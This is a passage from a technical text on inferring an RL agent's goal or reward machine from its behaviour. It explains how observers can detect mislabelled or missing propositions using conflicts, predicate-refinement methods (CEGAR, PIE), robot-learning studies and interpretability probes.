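More data helps when a labeller's errors are independent from one reading to the next. If a labeller is right 80% of the time, the majority of five readings is right 94% of the time, and the majority of fifteen is right 99.6% of the time. The learner still has to allow for the error rates, because random errors can favour one of two goals that would otherwise fit the data equally well. Suppose `coin` and `right_end` are always true together, and each of 20 recordings ends when the agent reaches both. A program computes `right_end` perfectly from coordinates, but its `coin` detector misses 10% of coins. On average, F coin is then true of 18 recordings and F right_end of all 20. A search that counts matches would return F right_end only because the `right_end` detector is more accurate.

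Systematic errors are more serious. If a labeller always calls pyrite `gold`, fifteen readings will all give the same wrong label. Under the 80% assumption, Verginis and colleagues' update would assign that label a probability of 0.985 after three readings, and a higher one after each further reading. The condition for their guarantee fails, but nothing in the readings shows this.

Other evidence may reveal the error, depending on what the observer can see. Suppose an observer without access to rewards watches a robot that collects both gold and pyrite. Every trace has the form "gold, then depot", so the search returns a small machine that fits them all. The machine's proposition `gold` actually means "gold or pyrite", and the observer never learns that the robot collects pyrite.

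True rewards can reveal the mistake. Pyrite at the depot earns nothing, so identical label traces lead to different rewards. The methods differ in whether they use this information:

| Method | Information beyond the labels | If pyrite is always labelled `gold` |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting each label | None | Error goes unnoticed |
| Independent updating | A probability for each label | Error goes unnoticed |
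| Network that predicts from history | True machine states during training | Can learn to correct the error if the training data include pyrite |
| Verginis and colleagues | Rewards and repeated sensor readings | Rewards contradict the labels, but only sensor readings revise the labels |
| Prob-IRM | Certain knowledge of each episode's outcome | Predictions stay poor, but the program may dismiss the contradiction as noise |

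The network is the only one of these that can repair the labels, which it does by learning from correct answers. The simpler rule for the mining grid can't repair them because it only ignores repeated digs. After a robot has dug in both pyrite cells, that rule gives a probability of 1 − 0.4 · 0.7 = 0.72 that the robot has gold.

Prob-IRM's tolerance of noise is a disadvantage when the labels don't distinguish success from failure. Suppose 70 deliveries of gold succeed and 30 deliveries of pyrite fail, all with the same labels. No machine can fit both groups, so ILASP incurs the penalty for one of them and still returns a machine. The prediction error would stay high however often the program relearned the machine. A person who noticed this would have reason to suspect the labels or the vocabulary, but the program would only learn another machine.

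In CoinRun, a labeller trained on the original levels could make the same kind of mistake by labelling the end of the level `coin`. When the coin is placed elsewhere and the agent runs past it to the end, most successful runs would seem to confirm `F coin`, and more recordings would only make the evidence look stronger. The game's rewards would expose this error, because the agent often receives no reward at the moment labelled `coin`, but rewards can't expose reasoning shortcuts.

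Comparing labels with images can reveal wrong labels even without rewards. If a tenth of the moments labelled `gold` really show pyrite, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled moment. But the checker has to be able to tell the two minerals apart.

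## How a missing proposition can be detected and supplied

If the vocabulary has no proposition for what matters to the agent, checking labels against images doesn't help, because every label can be correct and the inferred goal still wrong. An observer can often discover the omission, however, because it leads to contradictions that no formula or reward machine over the vocabulary can explain.

### Three kinds of conflict

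| Conflict | Contradiction | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict conflict | An accepted and a rejected trajectory have the same label trace | Verdicts or rewards |
| Memory conflict | The agent behaves differently in the same state after two histories with the same label trace | The agent's action probabilities after many histories |
| Reward conflict | No reward on the labels makes the observed policy optimal | The agent's action probabilities, and a model of how it chooses |

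In the five-cell corridor without a coin, every label over the vocabulary {`coin`} is empty, so walking from cell 1 to cell 5 produces the same labels as taking four steps against the left wall. If a teacher accepts the first run and rejects the second, there is a verdict conflict. A careless teacher or a wrong label can also cause one, so the observer should repeat the question and check the labels of both runs before adding a proposition.

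As an example of a memory conflict, suppose the agent is rewarded only the first time it reaches cell 5, and compare the histories 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4. As before, the agent steps right from cell 4 with probability 0.63 after the first history and 0.5 after the second, so its reward machine must be in different states after the two histories. But both histories have six empty labels, so any machine over {`coin`} is in the same state after both. The histories must have equal length because a machine could otherwise tell them apart by counting steps. They differ only at the fifth step, so the missing proposition has to distinguish cell 3 from cell 5.

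The same test can reveal that the recorded states leave something out. Suppose the agent walks right when a lamp is on and left when it is off, but the observer records only the agent's cell. The agent's earlier steps then help predict its later ones, so the agent appears to have memory. If the lamp is on only in the evening, the observer can find that the agent behaves differently in morning and evening recordings after identical sequences of cells. No labelling function over cells can explain this difference, so the observer has to add the lamp's status to the state.

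*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) distinguishes memory that tracks progress through a task from memory that makes up for seeing only part of the environment. For example, if an agent walks toward a coin it saw earlier but can no longer see, a memory conflict may point to a proposition such as "the agent has seen the coin on the left". This proposition helps explain the agent's behavior but need not appear in its goal.

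### An agent with no reason to walk right

Now suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in cell 5. Its choices depend only on its current cell, so there is no memory conflict, and nobody has supplied verdicts. With the discount factor and randomness weight used earlier, the agent steps right with these probabilities:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
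| Probability of stepping right | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Over the vocabulary {`coin`}, all labels are the same. A reward machine could still emit different rewards at different times, but the agent's moves couldn't change them. Every policy would earn the same total reward, so only the bonus for randomness would depend on the agent's choices. As Shehab and colleagues note, this kind of agent has a unique optimal policy, which here is to step left or right with probability 0.5 in every cell. The observed agent prefers to step right everywhere, so no reward machine over {`coin`} can explain its policy.

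In general, an observer can look for a reward conflict by solving linear equations. With a randomness weight of 1 and moves that always succeed, the reward for taking action a in state s and reaching s′ must satisfy

r = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′)

where V(s) is the agent's expected future reward from s, including the randomness bonus. The observer knows π and solves for r and V, with the constraint that r must be the same whenever the label is the same. For a machine with more than one state, r and V also depend on the machine state.

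For a one-state machine, bumping into the left wall gives r = ln 0.37 + 0.1V(1), and bumping into the right wall gives r = ln 0.76 + 0.1V(5). The two bumps have the same label, so their rewards must be equal, which makes V(5) about 7.2 lower than V(1). But the agent prefers to go right from cells 2 and 4, so V(3) must be higher than V(1), and V(5) must be higher than V(3). No V satisfies all of these conditions. If the observer adds `right_end`, the two bumps can have different rewards, and the equations have a solution in which a step into cell 5 earns 1 more than any other step.

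This test depends on the randomness bonus. Without it, when all rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, including one that always goes right. Even with only a few recordings, an observer can compare the agent with a random walker, which would take ten steps right in a row about once in a thousand attempts. But a robot with a faulty wheel might also drift to the right and cause a reward conflict. A conflict therefore means that at least one of the vocabulary and the model of the agent is wrong, and the observer has to find out which.

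### When no conflict appears

If the coin is back in cell 5 and the observer's vocabulary is {`right_end`}, an agent that really wants the coin will produce none of the three conflicts, however many recordings the observer collects. This is because `coin` and `right_end` are true in exactly the same states.

The observer therefore needs new situations, such as the earlier one with the coin in cell 1 and the agent starting in cell 3. A reward on `right_end` alone can't explain why the agent goes left here but went right when the coin was in cell 5. This can reveal that a proposition is missing even if the observer has never thought of `coin`. Choosing what to change is difficult. With ten movable objects, trying every combination of moved and unmoved objects takes 1,024 experiments. Moving one object at a time takes ten, but it misses any effect that appears only when two objects move together.

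The absence of conflicts is also weaker evidence when the vocabulary is large. If the vocabulary has a proposition for each cell, different sequences of cells always have different label traces. As long as the coin stays in cell 5, no verdict or memory conflict can then occur unless the data contain errors. An observer could easily mistake this for evidence that the vocabulary is complete.

### Turning a conflict into a predicate

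Program verification offers a systematic way to repair a vocabulary after a conflict. When a program has too many states to examine individually, a verifier builds an abstract model that groups states in which the same predicates are true, as a labelling function does with propositions. The verifier then looks for a path through the groups that leads to an error.

Suppose a program starts with x = 0 and repeatedly adds 2, and the verifier has to show that x never equals 5. If the only predicate is "x = 5", it divides the program's states into two groups. The group "x is not 5" contains 3, and adding 2 to 3 gives 5, so the abstract model contains a path to the error. The real program can't follow this path, because x starts at 0 and stays even. The verifier has put 0 and 3 in the same group, although only 3 leads directly to the error.

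A new predicate should separate 0 from 3. "x is even" does this and also completes the proof, because adding 2 to an even number never gives 5. "x is less than 3" separates them too, but the program later reaches 4, which is in the same group as 3. The verifier would then find another false path and need another predicate.

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated this procedure. Their program derives an initial abstract model from the control structures of the program it checks, analyzes false counterexamples and refines the model to remove them. It keeps the model small by describing some variables in more detail than others. The conference version, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), includes a test on a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches. Each latch stores one bit, so the design has up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states,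 and adding detail only where a counterexample requires it helps greatly.

Padhi, Sharma and Millstein (2016), in *Data-Driven Precondition Inference with Learned Features*, apply a similar idea to labelled examples. Their tool, PIE, infers preconditions, the conditions on a function's inputs under which it behaves as intended. Earlier tools needed a fixed list of atomic predicates, which limited the preconditions they could find. PIE adds predicates when it needs them. Padhi (2020), in *Data-Driven Learning of Invariants and Specifications*, describes the algorithm in detail:

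1. It evaluates every known predicate on every example.
2. It looks for examples on which all the predicates have the same values, but which include both a good and a bad one. It passes at most 16 of these to the next step.
3. It tries expressions from small to large until one is true of the good examples and false of the bad ones, and adds that expression to the list.
4. Once no conflicts remain, it combines the predicates into a small formula that fits all the examples.

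Padhi illustrates this with a function that takes part of a string, given a starting position and a length. The initial predicates test only whether each number is positive or negative. Taking one character of "pie" from position 1 works, but taking three causes an error. All four predicates have the same values in both cases. PIE resolves this conflict by adding the predicate "start plus length is at most the length of the string".

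The same procedure can produce the proposition `coin` in the corridor example. Suppose the observer knows the agent's cell a and the coin's cell c, and has a verdict on the last moment of each of four recordings. The vocabulary contains only `right_end`, and new expressions can use a, c, 0, + and ≤.

| a | c | Verdict | `right_end` | a ≤ c | c ≤ a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | accepted | true | true | true |
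| 5 | 3 | rejected | true | false | true |
| 3 | 3 | accepted | false | true | true |
| 2 | 5 | rejected | false | true | false |

`right_end` is true in both recordings that end in cell 5, but the teacher accepted only one of them. The smallest expression that separates them is a ≤ c. The recordings that end in cells 3 and 2 still conflict, since `right_end` is false and a ≤ c is true in both. The smallest expression that separates them is c ≤ a. No conflicts remain, and the formula "a ≤ c and c ≤ a" fits all four verdicts. It is true exactly when the agent is on the coin, and the program no longer needs `right_end`.

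If the coin had always been in cell 5, the only recordings would be those with c = 5. `right_end` separates these, so the program would stop without considering the coin's cell.

PIE inferred the correct precondition in 87 of 101 tests on functions from OCaml libraries, using 6,400 random inputs per test. It needed an average of 1.5 new predicates, whereas generating every predicate up to the required size in advance would have produced an average of more than 1,600. Examining several conflicting examples at once also helps, because with only one pair, PIE is more likely to add an overly specific predicate that happens to separate them. But if it receives all the conflicting examples together, it may have to find the whole precondition in one step, which takes longer and fails more often.

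For goal inference, this rule for adding predicates has an advantage over selection by planning time, because a conflict reveals a distinction needed to explain the verdicts or the agent's behavior. Someone still has to choose the raw quantities and operations. Padhi shows that, given unlimited time and memory, PIE will find a suitable predicate if one can be built from its operations. In ten of the 14 failures, PIE needed a statement about every element of a collection, which those operations couldn't express.

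Finding a predicate is also harder when the examples are trajectories. With PIE, the input that caused an error is known, but an observer comparing an accepted trajectory with a rejected one can't tell which moment mattered. If the two differ at 50 steps, a new proposition could separate them at any of those steps. Pairs that differ at only one step, like the histories in the memory example, are much more informative. A programmer can also run a function on thousands of random inputs, while someone watching an agent may have to wait a long time for a useful pair.

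### When a robot cannot explain its teacher

Exact conflicts are rare in data from people, because people are inconsistent even when a robot knows every feature they care about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, therefore measure how well the robot's best explanation fits. Their model gives a demonstration ξ the probability

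P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · θᵀΦ(ξ))

Here Φ(ξ) lists the values of the known features, such as total distance from the table, and θ gives their weights in the person's cost function. A large β means the person reliably chooses low-cost trajectories, and β = 0 means they choose at random. Most earlier methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with θ. If β is low for every θ, no combination of known features explains the demonstration, and the robot can stop and ask for help.

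Twelve people guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's program represented three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 possible sets of weights for them and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

| What people tried to do | Was the feature known? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct weights with high β for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
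| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for every set of weights |
| The same, with the person in another position | No | Some demonstrations gave high β for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, correct from all 12 |

The change of position produced the same blind spot as in the corridor. From the new position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal. Other people kept the path away from their body but ignored the laptop, and β was low for these demonstrations. Combining all 12 varied demonstrations reduced the ambiguity but didn't remove it. β was lower than when people had really tried to avoid the laptop, but avoiding it still looked somewhat more likely than the alternatives.

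The table task nearly caused a false alarm. Under the robot's definition of closeness, the best path drops straight to the table and stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so closeness to the table seemed to explain their behavior poorly, even though the robot already had that feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. They also warn that a more expressive set of goals is more likely to contain a wrong goal that fits the data, so the robot needs more varied data to detect a missing feature.

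Their measure would not be informative in the corridor without a coin. Every path there has the same label trace and therefore the same cost, so the model gives every path the same probability whatever the value of β. The observer's estimate of β would therefore reflect only the observer's prior. It would be better to compare the agent directly with a random walker, as in the reward conflict.

Bobu and colleagues also studied physical corrections, in which a person pushes the robot while it is moving. They estimate β from how much effort the person wasted:

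β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose the only feature the robot knows is the cup's distance from the table, and someone pushes mostly sideways to turn the cup upright. The push also lowers the cup slightly, but a much weaker downward push would have lowered it by the same amount. The estimate of β is therefore low, so the robot mostly ignores the change in height instead of learning that the cup should be lower.

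Recorded corrections from 12 more people supported this idea. Estimates of β were significantly higher when people corrected a feature the robot knew. In a separate study, 12 participants corrected the robot on four tasks, two of which involved an unknown feature. Estimating β brought the robot's trajectories significantly closer to the desired ones on those two tasks than a method that learned from every push, with no significant difference on the others. Participants also reported less unintended learning. However, they didn't find the robot significantly better at completing the tasks or understanding what they wanted, since it had only learned to disregard pushes it couldn't explain.

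*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) proposes that a robot learn each missing feature separately, then learn how the features combine into a reward. It argues that listing every relevant feature in advance is impossible for most real tasks, and that learning features and reward together from demonstrations works poorly. Demonstrations show people's preferences for a task, and a flexible model can explain the same demonstrations with many different features.

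In the corridor, a person could teach `coin` by placing the coin in different cells and marking the moments when the agent is on it. The person could separate `coin` from `right_end` this way because they know which distinction to demonstrate. The approach suits household robots, whose owners know what they want. It is harder to use on an agent whose training gave it a goal nobody intended, because no teacher knows which proposition is missing.

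### Candidates from the agent's own network

The agent's neural network may contain the missing feature even if nobody can name it. Researchers can look for features in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an observation. But a network can represent a feature without relying on it. If a program can read the coin's position from an agent's activations, the agent may use that position to choose its moves, or the position may be only a by-product of processing the image.

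An intervention can test whether the agent uses the coin's position. In the corridor, a researcher could alter the activations so that they represent a coin in cell 1 while the image still shows it in cell 5. If the agent then turns left, the represented position influences its choices. If the agent's behavior doesn't change, the intervention may have missed the part of the network that matters, or the agent may not use the coin's position.

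In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) performed this kind of test on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They first trained probes, which are small models, to predict concepts relevant to planning from the network's activations. They then studied how plans form inside the network and intervened on the activations to check that these plans affect the agent's behavior. The plans appeared at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation before acting.

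These interventions are good evidence that the agent uses the concepts, which a probe alone cannot show. But the method is better for testing candidate propositions than for finding them, because researchers have to choose which concepts to look for. A concept that affects behavior may also belong to a plan rather than a goal. For example, "the agent will push this box left" helps explain the next move, but the agent may be pushing left only to get the box onto its target.

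Schut, Tomašev and colleagues come closer to supplying new candidates in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, and looked for ones that go beyond existing human knowledge. Four top grandmasters improved at solving positions that illustrated these concepts. This suggests that a network can contain useful concepts nobody has listed, and that experts can learn them. But the improvement doesn't show that AlphaZero relies on a concept when choosing a move. Showing that would take an intervention like Bush and colleagues'.

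Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for trying to extract a complete vocabulary from the network instead of searching for individual concepts. They are trained to rebuild another network's activations by combining a few features from a large learned list. If the list were complete, unique and made of features that can't be broken down further, it would be a natural set of atomic propositions, or at least of measurements from which to define them.

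Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give strong reasons to doubt this for large language models. By stitching together autoencoders of different sizes, they showed that the lists are incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, and found that features from a large list often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. They suggest either finding another method or choosing a list size to suit the task. An observer who takes propositions from an autoencoder therefore still has to choose a vocabulary, much as one would expect from Goodman's argument.

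Leask and colleagues' results concern how features divide up, and don't establish which features influence the model's behavior. An autoencoder could still suggest useful candidates for an observer to test with interventions, even if its list of features isn't the only correct one.

Looking inside the network doesn't remove the problem of coextensive propositions either. To train separate probes for `coin` and `right_end`, the observer needs images in which the two differ, and can create some by drawing the coin in another cell. But showing the agent these images puts it in a new situation, where its next move may reveal which proposition matters without any probe. Looking inside the network is more useful when the observer doesn't know what to change in the images. If a feature responds to something unexpected, such as the texture of the end wall, the observer can change that and see how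 the agent behaves.
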